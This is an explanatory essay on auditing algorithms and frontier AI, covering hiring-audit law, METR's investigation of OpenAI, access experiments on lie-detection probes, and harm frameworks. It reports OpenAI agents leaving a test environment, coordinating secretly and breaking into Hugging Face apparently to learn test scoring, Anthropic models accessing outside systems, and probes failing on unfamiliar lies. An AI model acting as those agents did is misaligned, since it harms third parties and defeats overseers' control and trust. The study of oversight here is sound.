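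This was a failure across all patients, so nobody needed to compare groups to find it. Any large customer had the scores and the patients' outcomes on file and could have done the same study years earlier, but no rule required one.

### New York City's audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to score job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

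The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum ratio.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers whose documents they couldn't find may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.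 Employers decide whether their tools qualify, and they don't have to publish the decision.

An employer with no audit on its website might have no scoring tool, might have one that it considers outside the law because recruiters also read the résumés, or might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published audits are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. But suppose 100 employers use scoring tools, and 20 of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If those 20 employers decide that the law does not apply to them, no published audit will show a ratio below 0.8, even though none of the tools has become fairer.

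A wider search, up to November 2024, found 44 public reports. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Much of that software has some automated scoring, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it the law covers.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Complaints were bound to be a weak source of evidence, since rejected candidates rarely know how a tool scored them or anyone else. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Officials had examined 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible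 violations.

### Six days at OpenAI

Some frontier companies have given outsiders much more access than Northpointe gave ProPublica, but the companies have set the terms. The best-documented case is the outside investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that investigation in unusual detail.

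Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days in OpenAI's offices. They had agreed seven questions with the company beforehand. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for any such investigation, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the security test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

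The agreement ruled out questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. But METR considers root causes central to a full investigation, which it thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

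The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the investigation covered a single week. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but METR confirms that nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

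OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

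In other respects OpenAI was forthcoming. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided 1,196 records from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until its last day. A two-day investigation would have produced a poorer account, and readers could not have known what it had missed.

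Even six days was too short for people to read the records, which often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Sol often accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. ProPublica had far less access when it studied COMPAS, but Northpointe could not choose ProPublica's questions or edit its findings, and ProPublica did not have to worry about losing future invitations.

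### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators still have less power than the companies they assess.

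Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

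Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

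OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR's work includes monitoring and alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

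*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Zvi's newsletter, describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may report what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

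These terms are clearly better than those of the July investigation, especially in the time allowed. Zvi welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement supports his argument, since it offers each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the needs of the evaluation.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right about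 that, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation less informative, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an embedded evaluator may see training methods that would be valuable to a competitor, and may work for that competitor next. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But supervision could make employees less candid, and a ban would be a serious constraint in so small a field, where METR has already had to investigate incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

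The harder problem is that details of how a company trained a model are commercially sensitive but may also best explain why the model misbehaved. The redacted passage about the main model in the Hugging Face attack concerned how that model was trained.

Privacy and security can be good reasons to limit an outside audit. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release patients' records, and people's chatbot conversations can be just as personal. A detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But a company can also use these reasons to stop an audit it dislikes, and outsiders will struggle to tell when it is doing so. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the New York University researchers who received a cease-and-desist demand while studying how Facebook delivers advertisements.

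All of this supports limiting what auditors publish more than limiting what they see. In every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, including those for company accounts and nursing homes, auditors had some access to confidential information. Access can also be indirect. For example, NIST tests face-matching software through a special interface, so vendors don't have to hand over their models.

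Sometimes the auditor needs secrecy, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. William Isaac and Kristian Lum, who had simulated predictive policing in Oakland ten years earlier, were among the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote about the pilot.

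### Which audit designs worked in other industries

Raji and colleagues found the strongest evidence on the question of who chooses and pays the auditor. They cite a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits that Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the trial, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered.

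Car emissions testing provides similar evidence. Owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and testing stations with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that should fail. The second finding is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's business with Accenture, though it doesn't show how Faculty's staff will behave.

A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that familiarity can also make an auditor lenient. The evidence on whether replacing auditors regularly helps is mixed, because new auditors lack their predecessors' knowledge of the company. This could be a severe problem at a frontier developer. METR's team needed most of its six days just to become fluent in the code words that the agents had invented.

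Auditors also do worse when the company filters what they see. A study of factory monitoring done by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the firm's audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews. By that standard, METR's second set of records was better evidence than its first, because a plain search for message-board activity left OpenAI less room to choose what to include.

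The evidence on publishing results is less consistent. In one study, food businesses followed safety rules more closely when they had to disclose their inspection results, but other studies found such schemes ineffective. The American board that inspects financial auditors compromises by keeping certain defects private if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule could give AI companies time to fix a dangerous flaw before the details are published.

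Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors, set their standards and decide who may audit whom. They caution that their survey is selective and that one feature may work only in combination with another. For example, access may be of little use if the auditor isn't independent.

Illinois has adopted part of this in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Outsiders can check a company's revenue much more easily than whether a hiring score "substantially assists" a recruiter, so it should be easier than in New York City to tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. But developers will still hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

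California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they do not have to be audited. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an audit every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Through the suit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, a power that none of the evaluators' contracts provide.

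## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A court can order OpenAI to produce documents, and evaluators have negotiated access to its models and staff. The value of such access depends on what the auditor is looking for, and experts disagree about how much an auditor can learn without it.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than access to a model's inputs and outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor with only this black-box access has to guess which ones matter. A limited number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so find failures far more efficiently than by trial and error. Researchers first developed several of the most effective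 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, on open-weight models.

Internal access might also provide better reassurance. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it did not. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence. A classifier that could tell would be less informative, because a model may hold that information without acting on it, as with the gender information left in debiased word embeddings.

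mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by a working algorithm auditor, rejects this case point by point. On the blogger's view, an audit should establish whether a system treats people badly, as the health-care program treated Black patients, and leave the cause to engineers. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. The blogger calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and doesn't mind odd internal reasoning in a system that consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. Nor do black-box auditors have to guess at inputs, because they can use all the historical records they can get.

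This is a good description of how to audit a hiring tool or a risk score. But a model awaiting release has no historical records, and an audit of a system already in use needs genuine ones. According to the blogger, those records often come from the company that runs the algorithm.

### Three resources in one experiment

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to a model's internals, data and computing power. A small neural network, which they call a probe, played the auditor. It received whatever information a real auditor would have and produced a finding. The procedure had four steps:

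1. Choose an audit task and a measure of success.
2. Fix how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how many parameters it has.
3. Train the probe on cases with known answers, then test it on new ones.
4. Repeat for every combination of the three resources, and look for combinations that do equally well.

The last step shows how many extra queries would make up for a lack of internal access. If 100 queries without internal access worked as well as 10 with it, a company wanting to protect its trade secrets could offer auditors more queries instead.

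A neural network passes an input through layers of intermediate values, called hidden layers, before it gives an answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. At higher levels, it also received the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was a bias audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, including which of two groups a person belonged to. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the classifiers would vary widely in bias. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.20.

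Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Suppose an auditor simply counts approvals in *n* queries, half from each group, when the true rates are 60% and 40%. The standard error of the estimated gap is

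√(0.24/(*n*/2) + 0.24/(*n*/2)) = √(0.96/*n*)

That is 0.49 for 4 queries and 0.10 for 100. Looking at the hidden layers for the same four people reveals little about how the model would treat everyone else.

### Detecting manipulated answers

The second task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers. Half of the reported answers were real, and half were answers to a different input, chosen to look plausible.

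They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The 63.6% that ProPublica calculated for COMPAS is a similar measure.

When the probe received only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer could have been genuine, and the probe had not learned enough about the model to tell whether a given answer was. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the input that later layers lose, which would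 help the probe detect a mismatch.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. The simulated developer also passed on the model's real internal values for the other input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking several layers convincingly to be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

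The best-known bias auditors largely avoided this problem by not relying on the developer's word. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores from a sheriff's office, and Buolamwini and Gebru tested the same face classifiers that paying customers used. An auditor who works from records the company supplies lacks this protection.

### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used replies from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction, which the probe did not see, told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had followed an instruction to deceive and normally got that statement right.

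The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe saw | Trained on 100 replies | Trained on 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all the sample sizes, the first hidden layer added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 replies were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. For Mistral, however, a large sample could make up for the missing layer. Smaller probes trained only on the text of 3,000 replies scored 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

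The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. The lower score is little better than COMPAS achieved at ranking defendants. In one of the new settings, a model denied knowing the answer to a question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question differently from how it normally did. On these multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds of lies.

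The hidden layers may contain traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, a probe could learn to recognise when a model is following such an instruction, which would not help detect lies told for another reason. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its score fell least on a set of lies about its own character, where the instructions sometimes also told it to lie.

Even an AUROC of 0.99 may not be good enough in ordinary use, where lies could be rare. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC could catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. In a million replies, if one in 1,000 were a lie, it would correctly flag 950 lies and wrongly flag about 50,000 honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67, set so that its two error rates are equal, would catch only about 62% of the lies and wrongly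 flag about 380,000 honest replies.

### What the experiments leave out

These experiments are better evidence of which resource matters for a task than of how much of it a frontier audit needs. The first two used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the probes in the third were trained on lies that the models told on request. All the simulated auditors were small networks trained on labelled examples, and other methods might do more with the same resources. Some comparisons also use the best of 64 runs at each setting, which overstates how well the probes typically perform.

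"Computing power" also had a narrow meaning, the size of the probe. Size made little difference to lie detection, where logistic regression, a standard method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes. An auditor might instead need computing power to retrain a frontier model or run an agent for days. Real auditors also rarely have thousands of replies already labeled as lies or honest answers.

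These experiments gave access to hidden layers at most, not to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that did include them, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others. Teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a language model. A team with weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access did not. This is more direct evidence about misalignment than the fairness experiment, but the successful team had both weights and data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. One team's failure also doesn't prove that the objective was impossible to find with black-box access.

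*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate reason to inspect training data, which is that somebody can tamper with it without leaving a visible sign in the finished model. The paper compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspecting the end product is not enough to establish safety.

### A proposal for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, with access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing hardware, governance records and staff interviews. How much access an auditor gets would depend on the scope of the audit and on how confident its conclusions need to be.

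The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level 1. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access.

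The case for studying the whole company rests on what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part and wrong about the overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved public product while the company runs a riskier model internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
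- Components that are safe separately become dangerous when developers combine them in an agent.
- The public service is secure, but the company stores the model's weights carelessly.

Settings also affected results in the bias audits, as with the confidence threshold in IBM's own test of its face classifier. How a general-purpose model is set up can make a larger difference. Manheim and colleagues note that developers had assumed text-only models could not carry out multi-step projects, until programs such as AutoGPT connected several copies of a model in 2023. An audit of the model's planned uses would not have covered such programs.

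Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one. This keeps the weights private, but the auditors would need some assurance that the developer had reported the real results.

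Several of the proposal's contributors worked for organisations that evaluate AI models, which could benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal's general approach to access still fits the experiments, where the value of seeing inside a model varied with the task. However, the lie-detection results raise doubts about level 4. If probes cannot recognise an unfamiliar kind of lie even with access to six hidden layers, access to internals will not be enough to rule out deception by a model, let alone by the company that controls what auditors see.

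### How far outside testing goes

Testing a system from the outside, as the bias audits did, is enough to show that it treats groups differently, if the auditor can get enough genuine outputs and, for comparing error rates, the correct answers. The same holds for frontier models, so an auditor would not need a chatbot's weights to find out whether it gives worse medical advice to people who write in African American English. Requiring deep access for every such audit could do harm, because only the few evaluators whom companies let inside could do the work. Goyal and colleagues contrast these evaluators with a larger group of outsiders who have less access but more independence.

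Being able to query a model can be more valuable than reading about it. METR's team read more than a thousand records of the Hugging Face attack, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved. An auditor who can query a model can change one condition and see what happens. When AISI added a line to an agent's instructions, for example, the number of attacks fell sharply.

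AISI's tests also show that outside methods can reveal serious misconduct by agents if it happens during the test. The tests are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because it may behave well in every situation the auditor thinks to try. Access to weights and training data gives the auditor more ways to look for a hidden objective, but current methods could still miss it.

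## Comparing harm frameworks with the AI incidents of 2026

Auditors have to decide which harms to look for, whatever access they get. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers and officials wrote several frameworks that list the ways software can hurt people and trace each harm to a cause. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explained how hiring software can discriminate without anyone intending it. In a 2017 conference talk, Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, divided harms into two kinds. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorted the causes of harm into six categories.

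Later frameworks were broader. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law whose rules depended on a system's purpose. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 works on harm from algorithms, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) addressed harms from AI agents.

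| Framework | What counts as the system | What counts as harm | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst, 2016 | A model that sorts job applicants | Lost opportunities for groups that the law protects | The employer's definition of a good worker, and records of past decisions |
| Crawford, 2017 | Software that distributes resources or depicts people | A group loses a resource or suffers a demeaning portrayal | Old stereotypes and inequalities that the software repeats |
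| Suresh and Guttag, 2019 | The whole process of building and using a predictive model | Worse outcomes for some of the people in its path | Choices at several points in that process, and injustice already in the world |
| European Commission, 2021 | A product with an intended use | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | Use in a sensitive setting, such as hiring or policing |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | A large language model in operation | 21 risks, from stereotyping to help with fraud | Training text, training method, product design or a malicious user |
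| Shelby and colleagues, 2022 | Software together with the society around it | Five types of harm to people, relationships and society | The interplay of technology and social power |
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | A system with some degree of agency | Slow or widespread damage, and loss of collective control | The system's agency, and the pressures on people to build and deploy it |

### Explaining unfair predictions

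Suresh and Guttag argued that "biased data", a common explanation for biased models, is too broad to help anyone fix them. In their example, an engineer discovers that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. A colleague's software for rating job candidates rarely favours women. He adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the software learns from human ratings and the new examples come with the same kind of ratings as the old ones.

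The smile detector had too few examples, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. The hiring software had a poor label, which they call measurement bias and which was also the fault in the health-care program. Their other four categories are:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but they describe an unjust world.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones. For example, a blood test for diabetes can mean different things in different ethnic groups.
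- Evaluation bias: the test data do not represent the people the model will serve, as with the face sets that vendors used before Gender Shades.
- Deployment bias: people use a model for something other than its original purpose, as when a judge uses a risk score to set the length of a sentence.

Barocas and Selbst had described a similar sequence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), warning about models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A model that is not good enough might learn to reject graduates of women's colleges because the employer always had. A model that is too good finds a real pattern that follows existing inequality. For example, the company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would leave. It dropped this measure because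 residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept using it. American law deals poorly with such cases, because an employer can defend a practice that hurts one group by showing that it predicts performance at work.

These accounts concern decisions about individuals. Crawford's talk also covered software that makes no decision. She said a system causes allocative harm when it "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. It causes representational harm when it reinforces the subordination of a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource. In Packt Hub's summary of her argument, allocative harm happens at one moment and is easy to count, while representational harm changes attitudes slowly and is harder to measure. Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm.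 In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Such an advertisement is demeaning in itself, and an employer who sees it may also turn the applicant down.

Shelby and colleagues kept Crawford's two types and added three. Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some groups, as Gender Shades found. Interpersonal harm includes stalking and invasion of privacy, and societal harm includes misinformation and damage to the environment. The five types fit the bias cases well. The interpersonal harms also include "loss of agency", which refers to people losing control over their own lives, for instance when they cannot contest an automated decision, and not to software that acts as an agent.

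### From language models to agents

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, marked each of the 21 risks they listed as "observed" or "anticipated". One of these risks was the use of language models to write code for cyberattacks. They classed it as a malicious use, in which a person wants to do harm and the model helps.

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, and the paper explicitly excluded risks that would depend on capabilities several years away. For some of those, it referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. William Isaac, who had worked on the Oakland policing simulation, was a co-author, so the paper's separation of present harms from later risks did not come from ignorance of either.

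Chan and colleagues wrote for the research community that had produced the bias audits, and argued that it should prepare for agents before companies deployed them widely. Instead of drawing a line between agents and other software, they described four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
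- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if designed to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions over a long period.

A factory robot can work unattended for weeks and still have little agency in this sense, because its actions affect only the product in front of it. Someone using a search engine for a literature review must still choose and read the papers, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

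### Agents that left their tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Goyal and colleagues add that OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites.

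On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Malicious code from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

The four characteristics that Chan and colleagues described separate these agents clearly from the systems in the bias audits.

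| Characteristic | COMPAS | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The vendor fixed the formula | The agents worked out their own methods |
| Directness of impact | A judge read the score and decided | The agents acted on real computers |
| Goal-directedness | The score estimated a risk and pursued nothing | The agents worked towards success in a test |
| Long-term planning | Each score stood alone | Hundreds of agents coordinated over several days |

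### What the earlier frameworks took for granted

The frameworks for classifiers depend on several conditions, such as a fixed task, that held for COMPAS and the health-care program but not in July 2026. In Suresh and Guttag's process, developers choose a label to predict, and every later step, including the test, depends on that choice. The OpenAI agents also had an assigned task, but the damage came from how they pursued it. Even a perfect test of whether they had solved the security problem would not have measured what they did to Hugging Face.

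The frameworks also require a known group of affected people. Barocas and Selbst were concerned with job applicants, and Suresh and Guttag with the "use population", meaning the people whose data the model receives after deployment. An auditor can list these people and compare groups among them. Such a list for OpenAI's test would not have included Hugging Face, which was neither a user of the agents nor a case for them to assess. Dividing users by race, sex or language would not have singled it out either.

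The third condition is an institution that acts on the output. Suresh and Guttag express this in their notation. If *f* is the model and *x* is what the records contain about a person, the decision *d* is

*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*)

where *z* is information from outside the model and *h* represents whatever turns a prediction into a decision, such as a judge, a doctor or an employer. A bad *h* can spoil a good prediction, and a good *h* can catch a bad one. With an agent, the output often is the action, and it changes what the model will see at the next step. Suresh and Guttag do describe a cycle in which decisions change the world and so the next round of data, but in their account people collect those data and train a model again. An agent can go round a similar cycle many times in an afternoon with the same weights.

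This condition applies less to Crawford's framework, because an insulting image label does harm even if nobody acts on it. Her category of representational harm could therefore cover a chatbot's words without much change, but not an agent's break-in.

The health-care program was about as capable in its second year of use as in its first. Suresh and Guttag did consider change over time, but their examples involve changes in the population, such as a model trained on data from the Boston of 30 years ago. Frontier models themselves have quickly become more capable. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes on software tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, or four doublings in about 13 months.

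Both figures need some caution. The first comes from a table that METR published before a correction that lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, and METR considers its tasks unsuitable for measurements above 16 hours. But even if the horizon doubled only every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, the period for which a bias audit remains valid under New York City's hiring law. An accurate audit of last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to what its successor can do. A longer time horizon does not make a model more likely to misbehave, but a model that does misbehave can carry out longer tasks.

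Finally, the early frameworks treat a test as a neutral measurement. Evaluation bias, as Suresh and Guttag define it, comes from unrepresentative test data or a badly chosen measure, and the remedy is to improve the data or the measure. In the Hugging Face case, being tested seems to have given the agents a reason to attack, since they were trying to learn about the scoring. A more representative set of security problems would not have removed that incentive, and better sampling does not correct for evaluation awareness either.

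Harm frameworks also assume, usually without saying so, that developers can identify a harm and, with enough care, resolve it. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022), which borrows from information security and uses Crawford's two types of harm, lists this among its "strong assumptions". OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. Biased scores had gone unnoticed for much longer, but once somebody found them, there was no doubt whose software had produced them.

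### How the EU Act changed

The European Commission's 2021 proposal put a similar view of AI into legal form. It sorted systems into tiers by intended use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict duties for high-risk ones, including hiring, credit, education, policing and the courts. Chatbots had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and most other software had no new duties.

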